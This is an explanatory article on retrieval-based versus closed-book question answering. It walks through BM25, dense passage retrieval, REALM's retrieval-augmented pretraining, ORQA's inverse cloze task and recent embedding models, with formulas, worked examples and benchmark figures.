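# Dense passage retrieval, REALM and closed-book models: what separates retrieval-based from closed-book question answering

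## What do open-book and closed-book mean in question answering?

Question answering is the part of natural language processing that deals with computer systems that answer questions asked in ordinary language. An open-book system retrieves or is given outside text when it answers. A closed-book model receives only the question and has to answer from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training.

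The names come from an analogy with exams that Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) drew in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* A system that can search an outside source is like a student who may bring the textbook, while a system without one is like a student who has to answer from memory. The researchers called answering without an outside source "closed-book question answering".

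### Open-domain questions and reading comprehension

Both kinds of system attempt open-domain question answering, which means answering factual questions on any subject without being told which document contains the answer. In reading comprehension, the system is given the right text along with the question. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues presented in *SQuAD* (2016), is widely used for reading comprehension. Paid crowdworkers read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, wrote questions about them and highlighted the words that answered each one. One paragraph defines precipitation as water that "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". A system can answer correctly without knowing anything about weather if it finds the phrase and treats "under" as marking a cause. Without the paragraph,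 the same question would be an open-domain one.

*REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) explains that the "open" in "open-domain" means only that the question comes without a document. The term is therefore not a synonym for "open-book". *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) calls the source of evidence "a modeling choice rather than a part of the task definition". Accordingly, its survey of task types lists GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that had no documents to consult, under open-domain question answering.

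Usage varies, though. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) define open-domain question answering as answering from a large collection of documents, which makes the documents part of the task. Roberts and colleagues left open whether closed-book answering is another approach to the same task or a separate and harder one. A wider definition that includes closed-book answering is more useful for comparing the two kinds of system, because both can then be evaluated on the same test.

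### Retriever and reader

Most open-book systems work in two steps. A retriever picks a few passages out of a large collection, and a reader produces the answer from the question and those passages. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) made this design standard with a system called DrQA, which searched the little over five million articles of English Wikipedia. The retriever compared the words and word pairs in the question with those in each article, gave rare ones more weight, and returned the five best matches. It used no machine learning. The reader, a neural network, scored each word in every paragraph of those five articles as a possible start and a possible end of the answer, then output the best-scoring stretch of text.

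DrQA's results also show how much harder the open-domain task is. Its reader answered 69.5% of the SQuAD development questions exactly when given the right paragraph, and 49.4% when given the right article but not the paragraph. When the system had to search all of Wikipedia, the figure fell to 27.1%. Retrieval failures explain only part of the drop, since the answer text appeared somewhere in the five retrieved articles for 77.8% of the questions. Chen and colleagues attributed many of the errors to sentences that were on topic but did not contain the answer. They also faulted the questions, whose writers were looking at a particular paragraph and often left out context needed for a search.

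Lee and colleagues wrote the two-step design as a sum. For a question *q*, a passage *b* and a span of words *s* within that passage,

$$S(b,s,q) = S_{\text{retr}}(b,q) + S_{\text{read}}(b,s,q)$$

and the system outputs the span with the highest total. In DrQA the first term is all or nothing: zero for the five chosen articles, minus infinity for the rest. However good the reader, it never sees the sixth article.

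A good deal therefore hangs on how the retriever ranks text. The usual yardstick is BM25, a keyword-matching formula that Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, trace to work on document retrieval in the 1970s and 1980s. Lecture slides by Clifton (2020), *Probabilistic Retrieval Models*, set out a general version. When nobody has marked any documents as relevant in advance, and each question word occurs once, it comes down to

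$$\text{BM25}(q,p)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N-n_t+\frac12}{n_t+\frac12}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,f_t}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{L}{L_{\text{avg}}}\right)+f_t}$$

The sum runs over the words *t* of the question. *N* is the number of passages in the collection and *n<sub>t</sub>* the number that contain the word, so the first factor is large for rare words. In the second factor, *f<sub>t</sub>* is the number of times the word occurs in this passage, and *L* is the passage's length. Including the length keeps long texts from scoring higher merely because they contain more words. The constant *k*<sub>1</sub> controls how quickly repeated occurrences stop adding to the score, and *b* controls how much length affects it. With the values that Karpukhin and colleagues chose (0.9 and 0.4), one occurrence in a passage of average length contributes a factor of 1, two contribute about 1.3, and the factor never exceeds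 1.9 however often the word occurs.

BM25 scores a passage on the question words it contains, so a synonym adds nothing to the score. In an example from Karpukhin and colleagues, someone asks "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The answer is in a passage that names Sala Baker as the actor who played the villain Sauron in the film trilogy. The words "lord" and "rings" raise that passage's BM25 score, as they would for any other passage about the films, but "villain" does not. A dense retriever turns questions and passages into lists of numbers (vectors) and compares those, and it can learn to treat "bad guy" and "villain" as close.

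Such mismatches are common. In *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) compared 100 quiz questions with Wikipedia text that answered them. In 41% of the pairs, synonyms were the main links between the question and the answering sentence.

### Where the weights get their facts

By 2020, dense retrievers, readers and closed-book models were usually all built from pretrained language models. Pretraining is a long first stage of training that uses ordinary text and no questions. A program hides some of the words, the model guesses them, and the program adjusts the model's weights to make the right guess more likely next time. Guu and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the currency of the UK with the words "of" and "pound" missing. Knowing English grammar is enough to fill in "of", but filling in "pound" requires knowing a fact. After enough such sentences, the weights hold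 many facts, though nobody entered them as facts and it is hard to tell where in the network they are.

Fine-tuning is the second, shorter stage, in which the model trains on examples of its intended task. Roberts and colleagues illustrate both stages with T5, a family of Google language models with between 220 million and 11 billion weights. In pretraining, T5 fills gaps in a sentence about Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882. In fine-tuning, it learns to answer questions with no accompanying text, so it must give Roosevelt's birth date without seeing that sentence.

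Models also differ in how they give an answer. BERT, the Google model that many readers of the time were built on, makes a prediction for each word of its input. It can therefore mark where an answer starts and ends in a passage, but it needs a passage to do so. T5 takes text in and writes new text, with or without a passage. An open-book system may use either method, but closed-book models like T5 have to write their answers. Every word of a marked answer can be traced to its place in a known passage, while a written answer may contain words that appear in no passage.

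### The questions and the scores

Much of the evidence comes from three collections of questions. One of them, *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019), draws on queries of eight words or more that several people had typed into Google. One example is "What does the zip in zip code stand for?", and the answer is "Zone Improvement Plan". The original task supplied a whole Wikipedia page with each question. Lee and colleagues made the open-domain version by discarding the page and keeping only questions with answers of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words), which left 3,610 questions for testing.

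TriviaQA's questions come from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, an Allied attempt to capture islands in the Aegean during the Second World War. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. Joshi and colleagues built the collection for reading comprehension, with about six documents per question, but open-domain researchers ignore those documents too.

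WebQuestions is older and smaller. *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs* (Berant, Chou and colleagues, 2013) introduced the dataset. The questions come from Google's search suggestions, and crowdworkers answered them with entries from Freebase, a database of facts. For example, the answer to "What part of the atom did Chadwick discover?" is the neutron.

The people who asked the questions in Natural Questions and WebQuestions did not know the answers. The quiz writers behind TriviaQA's questions did, and quiz writers tend to include many hints. Lee and colleagues found that this difference affects which retriever does better. With the same kind of reader, BM25 led to 47.1% correct answers on TriviaQA and their own dense retriever to 45.0%. On Natural Questions, the dense retriever did better, with 33.3% to BM25's 26.5%. Although 41% of TriviaQA pairs depend on synonyms,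 its questions average 14 words, so a question can probably lose one or two words to synonyms and still share several names with the right passage.

These percentages are exact match scores, meaning the share of answers identical to a reference answer when capitalization, punctuation, extra spaces, and the words "a", "an" and "the" are ignored. Exact match is easy to compute and repeatable, but it sometimes marks correct answers wrong. For a question about where the US launches space shuttles from, the only reference answer in Natural Questions was "florida". T5 answered with the name of a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center and scored zero.

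Retrievers are scored separately by top-k accuracy, the share of questions for which at least one of the first *k* retrieved passages contains the answer. Karpukhin and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and report that BM25 placed the answer among its first 20 passages for 59.1% of the Natural Questions test set. A reader that can only select text from those 20 passages cannot answer a larger share correctly. Top-k accuracy can also overstate how useful the retrieved passages are, because a passage can contain the right words by accident. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about the number of districts in Alabama, where the answer is seven. A passage that calls Alabama one of seven states with a certain food tax contains "seven" but does not help answer the question.

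### Four papers from 2020

REALM came first, in February 2020. Guu and colleagues, at Google, pretrained a language model that could look up other text while it filled in hidden words. The closed-book T5 paper, by Roberts and colleagues, also at Google, followed the same month. Guu and colleagues compared REALM with T5, and Roberts and colleagues adopted REALM's practice of hiding names and dates in particular. In April, a team mostly at Facebook AI released Dense Passage Retrieval, or DPR, a dense retriever trained on pairs of questions and passages. RAG was the last of the four, introduced in May by Lewis, Perez and colleagues in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). It joins DPR's retriever to BART, a pretrained model that writes the answers.

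Lewis and colleagues called BART's weights their system's parametric memory and the searchable Wikipedia passages its non-parametric memory. Similarly, parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, while non-parametric knowledge is stored as text outside the weights, where people can read or change it. In their results, Lewis and colleagues list T5 as closed-book, and REALM and DPR as open-book.

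Open-book systems also store facts in their weights. The label specifies only what a system may consult when it answers, but the difference between the two kinds depends on what the system actually uses.

RAG provides some direct evidence that a model's weights store knowledge it can use in answers. On Natural Questions, it answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, though clues in those passages may have helped. Clearer evidence comes from the quiz clues RAG wrote about Ernest Hemingway. It seemed to depend on a particular passage for the first word or so of a book title and much less for the rest. When Lewis and colleagues gave BART the opening "The Sun" without any passages, it completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*.

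A system that can only select its answer from a passage is tied more closely to its passages, but its answer may still depend on what it learned in training. REALM and DPR both start from BERT, which can fill in "pound" as the currency of the United Kingdom without looking anything up. If such a system selects "pound" from a passage about British money, the correct answer alone doesn't show whether it relied on the passage or would have favoured that word anyway.

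## How does dense passage retrieval find the right text?

Dense passage retrieval (DPR) turns every passage in a collection into a vector, turns the question into another vector, and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Researchers had compared texts as vectors for decades, but keyword matching usually worked better. Before 2020, they commonly believed that a good dense retriever needed very many labelled examples or special pretraining. Karpukhin and colleagues built DPR to find out whether an ordinary set of questions and matching passages would be enough to train one.

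### From Wikipedia to an index

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* uses a copy of English Wikipedia dated 20 December 2018, with tables, lists and disambiguation pages removed. The remaining text is cut into non-overlapping blocks of 100 words, each preceded by its article's title, which gives 21,015,324 passages. The paper also tested natural paragraphs, but fixed-length blocks led to better retrieval and better answers.

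DPR has two encoders, one for passages and one for questions. Both begin as copies of the smaller standard version of BERT, which has about 110 million weights, and training then changes them separately. BERT produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token, including a special marker at the start of the text. DPR uses the marker's vector to represent the whole text. The positions in a dense vector don't correspond to particular words, unlike those in a keyword index vector (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models*).

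The score of a passage *p* for a question *q* is the dot product of their two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{768}E_Q(q)_i\,E_P(p)_i$$

To score a passage, DPR multiplies each of the 768 numbers in the question's vector by the number in the same position in the passage's vector, then adds up the results. Karpukhin and colleagues also tried straight-line distance, which worked about as well, and the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which worked less well.

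The passage encoder runs once over the whole collection, before any questions arrive. For each question, DPR runs only the question encoder and looks for the closest passage vectors. Comparing the question with every passage would take about 16 billion multiplications. DPR instead uses FAISS, an open-source vector search library, with an index that links each vector to several hundred of its neighbours. The search starts at one vector, moves to linked vectors that are closer to the question, and stops when it finds none closer. It compares the question with only a small fraction of the passages, so it may miss one that a full comparison would find.

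On one server, dense passage retrieval (DPR) processed 995 questions per second, returning 100 passages for each. Karpukhin and colleagues report 23.7 questions per second for BM25, but that is for a single processor thread reading its index from files, while DPR's index was in memory. If BM25's speed rose in proportion to the number of threads, it would match DPR at about 42 threads.

DPR's index takes much longer to build than BM25's. Encoding the passages took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs), and linking the vectors took another 8.5 hours on one server, while BM25's word index took about half an hour. At four bytes per number, DPR's vectors alone also fill about 65 gigabytes of memory. Adding a new passage later requires only one run of the passage encoder, but any change to the encoder makes all 21 million vectors out of date.

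### Why the question and the passage stay apart

DPR can encode passages in advance only because its passage encoder does not take the question as input. *RocketQA* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this dual-encoder design with the cross-encoder, a single network that processes the question and the passage together. In a cross-encoder, the words of the question and the passage attend to each other, so each can change how the network represents the other. This makes it better at judging whether a passage answers a question, but it can compute nothing until the question arrives.

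DPR's reader processes the question and passage together, and Karpukhin and colleagues report that it takes about 20 milliseconds for 100 passages. At that rate, reading all 21 million would take about 70 minutes per question. It would probably take far longer, since just encoding the passages once took eight GPUs most of a working day. The dot product avoids this work because it compares a vector that depends only on the question with one that depends only on the passage, so the passage vectors can be computed in advance. Any score that lets the two texts interact earlier would lose that property.

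The drawback is that a single vector has to represent a passage for every question anyone might ask about it. For the question "What is the body of water between England and Ireland?", DPR found a passage from the article on the Irish Sea. The passage gives the number of passengers who travel between Great Britain and Ireland each year and names the channels that connect the sea to the Atlantic. A cross-encoder could focus on the passenger traffic for one question and on the channels for another, but DPR has to encode both in the same 768 numbers before it receives any question.

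DPR still did better than BM25 on that question. BM25's top passage was about the organisation of British cycling and merely repeated the words "England" and "Ireland". BM25 did better on "Who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones?" It matched the unusual name and found a passage that identifies the actor, Paul Kaye, while DPR returned one about the Norwegian actor Pål Sverre Hagen. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that DPR's vectors lack the capacity to represent rare but important phrases.

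Search systems often add a second stage to recover some of what the dual encoder loses. Zhao and colleagues describe a fast retriever that reduces the collection to a short list and a slower model, a reranker, that then improves the list's order. A cross-encoder is fast enough for this second stage because it reads only the passages on the list, but this also means it cannot find a passage that the retriever missed.

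### Training on pairs of questions and passages

BERT's pretraining does not teach it to place a question near the passage that answers it, so the encoders need examples of such pairs. For Natural Questions, annotators had already marked the text that answers each question. Karpukhin and colleagues matched that text to their own passages, which left 58,880 training questions. TriviaQA and WebQuestions supply answers without suitable passages, so the researchers paired each question with the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer, and dropped the question if none of the top 100 did.

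DPR therefore learned partly from passages selected by BM25, which seems to do little harm. When Karpukhin and colleagues also used BM25-selected passages for Natural Questions, top-20 accuracy on the development set fell only from 78.1% to 77.1%.

Each training example consists of a question *q*, a right passage *p*<sup>+</sup> and *n* wrong ones, which researchers call negatives. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

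$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\text{sim}(q,p_j^-)}}$$

The fraction converts the scores into a probability for the right passage. Suppose a question scores 4 with the right passage and 2 and 1 with two others. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the right passage gets a probability of 54.6/64.7, or 0.84, and the loss is −log 0.84, or 0.17. The loss would be zero only if the right passage had a probability of 1.

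Training then raises the score of 4 and lowers the two wrong passages' scores, each in proportion to that passage's probability. The passage that scored 2 has a probability of 0.11 and the passage that scored 1 has 0.04, so training lowers the score of 2 almost three times as strongly. If the passage that scored 2 had scored 4 instead, the right passage's probability would have been 0.49 and the loss 0.72. A wrong passage with a very low score has almost no effect on training, so the choice of wrong passages matters a lot.

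### Choosing the wrong passages

Almost all of the 21 million passages are wrong for any given question, but only a few of them fit in a GPU's memory. DPR mainly solves this by reusing the passages already in the training batch. In a batch of 128 questions and their 128 right passages, the other 127 passages can serve as wrong passages for each question. One matrix multiplication scores all 16,384 combinations, without any extra encoding. Earlier dual encoders had also used this technique, called in-batch negatives.

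Passages that answer the other questions in a batch are usually about a different topic, so they are easy to reject. Karpukhin and colleagues therefore added a hard negative for each question, which is a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that does not contain the answer. Every question in the batch uses all of these hard negatives. The table shows how these choices affected retrieval accuracy, in percent, on the Natural Questions development set.

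| Wrong passages for each question | Top-5 | Top-20 | Top-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 right passages of other questions, from the whole training set | 42.6 | 63.1 | 78.3 |
| 7 right passages of other questions, from the same batch | 51.1 | 69.1 | 80.8 |
| 127 from the same batch | 55.8 | 73.0 | 83.1 |
| 31 from the same batch and 32 from BM25 | 65.0 | 77.3 | 84.4 |
| 127 from the same batch and 128 from BM25 | 65.8 | 78.0 | 84.9 |

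Taking each question's seven negative passages from the same batch improved top-5 accuracy by 8.5 points, although the number of negatives did not change. Karpukhin and colleagues think the larger number of question–passage pairs may explain the improvement. Hard negatives had the largest effect, adding 10 points in batches of 128. With hard negatives included, increasing the batch size from 32 to 128 questions added less than a point, and a second BM25 negative per question did not help. The gains are much larger in top-5 than in top-100 accuracy, so good negatives mainly move the right passage up the list.

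A passage used as a hard negative may still answer the question, even though nobody marked it as right. DPR excludes negatives that contain the answer, which removes most such cases when the answer is a name or a date but does not work for longer answers. Qu and colleagues studied the problem on MS MARCO, a collection of Bing search questions with 8.8 million passages, of which an average of only 1.1 are marked as right for each question. They examined the top-ranked unmarked passages for 100 questions and found that about 70% were relevant.

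Using such passages as negatives lowered the retriever's mean reciprocal rank from 33.3 to 26.0. This measure is 100 if a relevant passage always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. When the researchers used a cross-encoder to filter out the probable right answers, the figure rose to 36.4. Their full method also shared negatives between GPUs and used the cross-encoder to label extra questions. It reached a top-20 accuracy of 82.7% on Natural Questions, compared with 78.4% for DPR when trained on that collection alone.

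### How much better than keyword search?

Karpukhin and colleagues measured BM25's top-20 accuracy on the same questions at 59.1%, 19 points below DPR's. DPR also did better on TriviaQA (79.4% against 66.9%) and WebQuestions (73.2% against 55.0%), but BM25 did better on SQuAD (68.8% against 63.2%).

Karpukhin and colleagues give two reasons for DPR's weaker performance on SQuAD. The question writers reused words from the passages in front of them, which favors keyword search. The passages also came from so few articles that the training pairs covered a small, unrepresentative part of Wikipedia. DPR still gained something from those pairs, since a version trained on the other collections without SQuAD reached only 51.6% on SQuAD's questions.

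The comparison was somewhat unfair to BM25. In *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) ran the published DPR encoders with their own software and came within half a point of the original top-20 results, but their BM25 scores were clearly higher than the original ones. They could not determine why because the original BM25 code was not available. The table gives top-20 accuracy in percent for the version of DPR trained on several collections. CuratedTREC is a small collection drawn mainly from the question-answering tracks of TREC, a long-running series of retrieval evaluations.

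| Questions | BM25, original | BM25, replication | DPR, replication | DPR with BM25, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 62.9 | 79.5 | 82.7 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 76.4 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 62.4 | 75.0 | 77.5 |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 | 80.7 | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 71.1 | 52.0 | 75.0 |

DPR's lead remains large on Natural Questions and WebQuestions, but its lead on TriviaQA, whose long quiz questions suit keyword search, shrinks from about 12 points to 2.5.

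Karpukhin and colleagues had found that adding BM25's score to DPR's made little difference or made retrieval slightly worse on most collections, but Ma and colleagues found gains on all five (last column). They ranked passages by the DPR score plus a multiple of the BM25 score, and chose the multiple separately for each collection. It was 0.55 for Natural Questions and 28 for SQuAD, so the best ranking for SQuAD was almost entirely BM25's. Combining the two methods helps because they find different passages. On Natural Questions, their lists of 20 passages typically had only about two in common.

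DPR needed surprisingly few training examples. With only 1,000 question–passage pairs, it beat the original BM25 results on the Natural Questions development set, and it continued to improve up to the full 59,000. The margin at 1,000 pairs would presumably be smaller against the stronger BM25 of the replication. The encoders' training also carries over to other datasets. DPR trained only on Natural Questions reached 86.3% on CuratedTREC, compared with 79.8% after training on CuratedTREC's own 1,125 questions. Much of the encoders' ability evidently came from BERT's pretraining, and the pairs mainly taught them how to use it for retrieval.

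### Training the retriever and the reader together

DPR's retriever learns only to find passages, and a separate reader learns to answer from them. Lee and colleagues had instead trained their question encoder and reader together, so that they could use wrong answers to correct the retriever too. Karpukhin and colleagues tested a version of this, starting from a trained DPR question encoder and using the reader's errors to adjust it. They kept the passage encoder fixed so that they would not have to rebuild the index.

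They report an exact match score of 39.8 on Natural Questions for this joint training and compare it with 41.5 for the separate pipeline. However, the 41.5 is a test-set score, while their appendix gives 39.8 as a development-set score and says that the separate pipeline also scored 39.8 on that set. Joint training therefore made no difference to the score on the same questions. The trial was also limited, because the passage encoder was fixed and only the question encoder could learn from the answers.

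Better retrieval improves answers, but the gains shrink as retrievers improve. With the same kind of reader, replacing BM25 with DPR raised exact match on Natural Questions from 32.6 to 41.5. When Qu and colleagues gave DPR's own reader the passages that RocketQA retrieved, the score rose only to 42.0, and retraining the reader on those passages raised it to 42.8.

### Dense retrievers in 2025 and 2026

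Current dense retrievers, now usually called embedding models, still encode questions and passages separately and compare the vectors. Many use one network instead of DPR's two, and add a short label or instruction to distinguish questions from passages. Some are much larger than DPR's networks. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Alibaba models that have between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights and produce vectors of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that is built from the Gemini language model and produces a vector of 3,072 numbers for a text, an image, a recording or a video.

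Longer vectors make larger indexes. With 4,096 numbers per passage, DPR's collection would need about 344 gigabytes instead of 65. Developers therefore train many of these models so that the first part of a vector can also be used alone. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) applies the training loss to the first 128, 256 and 512 numbers as well as to all 768. On code retrieval tests, the model scored 78.7 with the full vector, 76.2 with 256 numbers and 71.4 with 128. Its text part has 271 million weights, not many more than DPR's two encoders together, and a compressed version runs on a phone in 191 megabytes of memory.

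Training data has grown much more than model size. Sourty, Chaffin and colleagues (2026), in *DenseOn with the LateOn*, trained a 149-million-weight model on 665 million pairs from public sources, more than 11,000 times as many as DPR had for Natural Questions. They then trained it further on 1.88 million pairs with hard negatives. Alibaba's team had a language model write about 150 million pairs and selected about 12 million of the best for the final stage. EmbeddingGemma 2 was trained mostly to reproduce the vectors of the larger Gemini Embedding 2, then at the end on pairs with right and wrong passages.

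The loss, though, still closely resembles DPR's, with in-batch and hard negatives. A common addition is a safeguard against treating correct passages as negatives because they weren't labelled, a problem Qu and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues, for example, ignore a supposed negative if its similarity to the question exceeds that of the labelled correct passage by more than 0.1.

One alternative keeps a vector for every token and compares each token in the question with the tokens in the passage. This keeps more detail than a single vector, and the system can still encode passages in advance, but it needs a much larger index. Sourty and colleagues trained both kinds of model from the same base model on the same data. On BEIR, a set of retrieval tests from many fields, the single-vector model scored 56.20 and the token-level model 57.22, on a scale where 100 means the most relevant texts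 always come first. After the researchers removed test material that overlapped with the training data, the gap widened, with scores of 58.81 and 61.36.

A smaller retriever can outperform a larger one. Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, compared 14 retrievers on BRIGHT, a set of difficult questions where finding the right text takes some reasoning. E5-Mistral, with 7 billion weights, took about 40 hours to encode the texts and 231 milliseconds per question, and scored 17.9 out of 100. SBERT, with 110 million weights, took 34 minutes to encode the texts and 12 milliseconds per question, and scored 14.9. Diver, a 4-billion-weight model built for this kind of question, had the best score, 29.4, and took 28 milliseconds per question.

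BM25 scored 14.5 on BRIGHT, slightly ahead of several smaller dense models, and search software still widely uses it alongside dense retrieval. In *The Fusion Tax* (September 2026), Chauhan and Agarwal found that the documentation of most current search tools recommends combining BM25 with dense retrieval. In their tests, the best way of combining them had a higher average score than their main dense retriever on all seven collections. But it ranked the relevant texts lower than the dense retriever alone did on between 8% and 21% of questions.

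How much BM25 helps depends on the strength of the dense retriever. Abdallah and colleagues found that adding BM25's scores with equal weight raised a weaker model, BGE, from 13.7 to 17.2, but lowered a stronger one, ReasonIR, from 24.1 to 21.2. The gains that Ma and colleagues found for DPR may therefore not hold for its successors, and Chauhan and Agarwal advise measuring both retrievers on the target collection before combining them.

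## How does REALM learn to retrieve without labelled passages?

REALM learns to retrieve by predicting words removed from ordinary text. It looks up passages, uses them to predict a missing name or date, and then raises the retrieval scores of the passages that made the correct prediction more likely. Unlike DPR, it doesn't need questions paired with passages that answer them. The method builds on ORQA, an earlier Google system.

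### ORQA and the inverse cloze task

Lee and colleagues designed ORQA (Open-Retrieval Question Answering) to train on questions and answers alone. It retrieves passages for a training question, looks for the answer string in them, and adjusts its weights to favour the places where the string occurs. This works only if the retriever already finds the answer fairly often. ORQA searches 13 million passages, and a retriever starting from scratch would almost never return one that contains the answer.

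Some matches are also accidental, like the "seven" in the food-tax passage for the question about Alabama's districts. A retriever that already favours relevant text will return fewer such passages.

Lee and colleagues therefore began with a training stage that needs no questions. In a cloze test, a reader fills in missing text from its context. The inverse cloze task gives the retriever a sentence and has it pick out the context the sentence came from. The sentence stands in for a question, and the context for the passage that answers it. In one example, the sentence says that "they" are slower than horses but have the stamina to outrun predators, and the right context is the surrounding text about zebras. Since the sentence never mentions zebras, the retriever can't find the context by matching that word.

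The loss has the same form as DPR's, with in-batch negatives. The batches hold 4,096 sentences, so each sentence has 4,095 wrong contexts.

The researchers removed the sentence from its context in 90% of the examples. They left it in the rest so that the retriever would also learn that shared words are a good sign of relevance. Exact match on the Natural Questions development set fell by almost 10 points when they always removed the sentence, and by 6 points when they never did. Never removing it gave nearly the same results as BM25, probably because the retriever could solve the task by matching words.

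After this stage, ORQA found the answer string in its first 5,000 passages for more than 90% of the training questions, and it skipped the others. Lee and colleagues tried starting from the vectors of two older language models, without the inverse cloze task. Those systems answered fewer than 4% of the development questions correctly, compared with 31.3% for ORQA.

ORQA encodes its passages once, after training on the inverse cloze task, and then keeps the passage encoder fixed, so only the question encoder and the reader learn from the questions. Karpukhin and colleagues saw this as a weakness, because nothing adapts the passage vectors to real questions. They also objected that the inverse cloze task takes a lot of computation and that ordinary sentences may be poor substitutes for questions.

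### Learning from hidden words

REALM adds another stage between the inverse cloze task and the training on questions. Zhao and colleagues call this kind of training retrieval-augmented pretraining.

Guu and colleagues illustrate it with a sentence about the "pyramidion" at the top of a pyramid, with that word hidden. The retriever turns the incomplete sentence *x* into a vector and finds the passages *z* with the closest vectors. The reader then takes the sentence together with one passage at a time and gives a probability for the hidden word *y*. REALM combines these probabilities in a weighted sum:

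$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}p(y\mid z,x)\,p(z\mid x)$$

Here *p*(*z*|*x*) is the probability of retrieving passage *z*, which REALM computes from the dot products of the sentence's vector with the passages' vectors, just as DPR's loss turns scores into probabilities. The other factor, *p*(*y*|*z*,*x*), is the reader's probability for the right word when it has that passage. The full sum runs over all 13 million passages, but REALM uses only the eight best candidates, on the assumption that nearly all the others have a retrieval probability close to zero.

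Training raises the logarithm of *p*(*y*|*x*). It can do this by improving the reader or by moving retrieval probability towards more helpful passages. Guu and colleagues worked out how one training step affects the retrieval score *f*(*x*,*z*) of each passage:

$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}r(z)\,\nabla f(x,z),\qquad r(z)=\left[\frac{p(y\mid z,x)}{p(y\mid x)}-1\right]p(z\mid x)$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which to change the retriever's weights. The step raises the passage's score if *r*(*z*) is positive and lowers it if *r*(*z*) is negative.

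Suppose the retriever finds two passages for the pyramid sentence. A general one about pyramids has a retrieval probability of 0.6, but with it the reader gives "pyramidion" a probability of only 0.1. A passage that mentions the pyramidion has a retrieval probability of 0.4, and with it the reader gives the word 0.8. The total is

$$p(y\mid x)=0.6\times0.1+0.4\times0.8=0.38$$

For the general passage, *r* = (0.1/0.38 − 1) × 0.6 = −0.44. For the passage that mentions the pyramidion, *r* = (0.8/0.38 − 1) × 0.4 = +0.44. Training therefore lowers the first passage's score and raises the second's, although nobody has labelled either passage as right or wrong. A passage's score rises whenever the hidden word is more probable given that passage than it is on weighted average across all the retrieved passages.

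The push weakens as the retriever improves. If the retrieval probabilities shifted to 0.2 and 0.8 while the reader stayed the same, *p*(*y*|*x*) would rise to 0.66 and the two weights would shrink to −0.17 and +0.17.

Guu and colleagues also give a real example, in which the word "Fermat" is missing from a sentence explaining that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct with straightedge and compass because 3 is a Fermat prime. BERT, which has no passages to consult, gave the right word a probability of 1.1 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. REALM retrieved a passage saying that 257 is a Fermat prime and that a regular polygon with 257 sides can therefore be constructed. With that passage, the reader gave "Fermat" a probability of 1.0. Summed over all eight candidates, the probability was 0.129, so the retriever cannot have given this passage a retrieval probability much above 0.13. If no other candidate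 helped, the passage's weight *r* would be about 0.87, and training would strongly increase its retrieval score.

### Making the passages matter

The retriever learns nothing if the reader gives the right word the same probability with every passage, because each ratio in the brackets of the formula for *r*(*z*) is then 1 and every weight is zero. This happens when the hidden word is so easy that any passage will do, or when all the retrieved passages are equally useless.

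REALM's pretraining uses salient span masking, which hides a name or a date, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969", whereas BERT's hides words at random, including easy ones like "of". A program trained to recognise names finds them, and a simple text pattern finds the dates. This masking proved crucial for REALM, although earlier researchers had seen no great benefit from it in ordinary BERT training. Guu and colleagues suggest that a retriever needs a more consistent signal because it learns only from differences between passages.

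Even some names are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence, so REALM always includes an empty document among its eight candidates. When no passage is needed, the retrieval probability can go to the empty document, and training doesn't have to reward an arbitrary passage for a correct guess.

The empty document also provides a way to measure how useful a passage is. Guu and colleagues take the logarithm of the probability the reader gives the right word when it has the passage, and subtract the logarithm of the probability it gives that word when it has the empty document. They call the difference the passage's retrieval utility. It is negative if the reader does better without the passage. In their experiments, retrieval utility rose steadily during pretraining and predicted later question-answering performance better than the model's overall success at filling in blanks did.

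When the sentences and the passages both come from Wikipedia, the retriever may find the passage a sentence was taken from, which still contains the hidden word. The reader can copy the word, so that passage gets a large positive weight. If this happened often, the retriever would mostly learn to look for exact copies of a sentence. To prevent this, REALM excludes the source passage from the candidates during pretraining.

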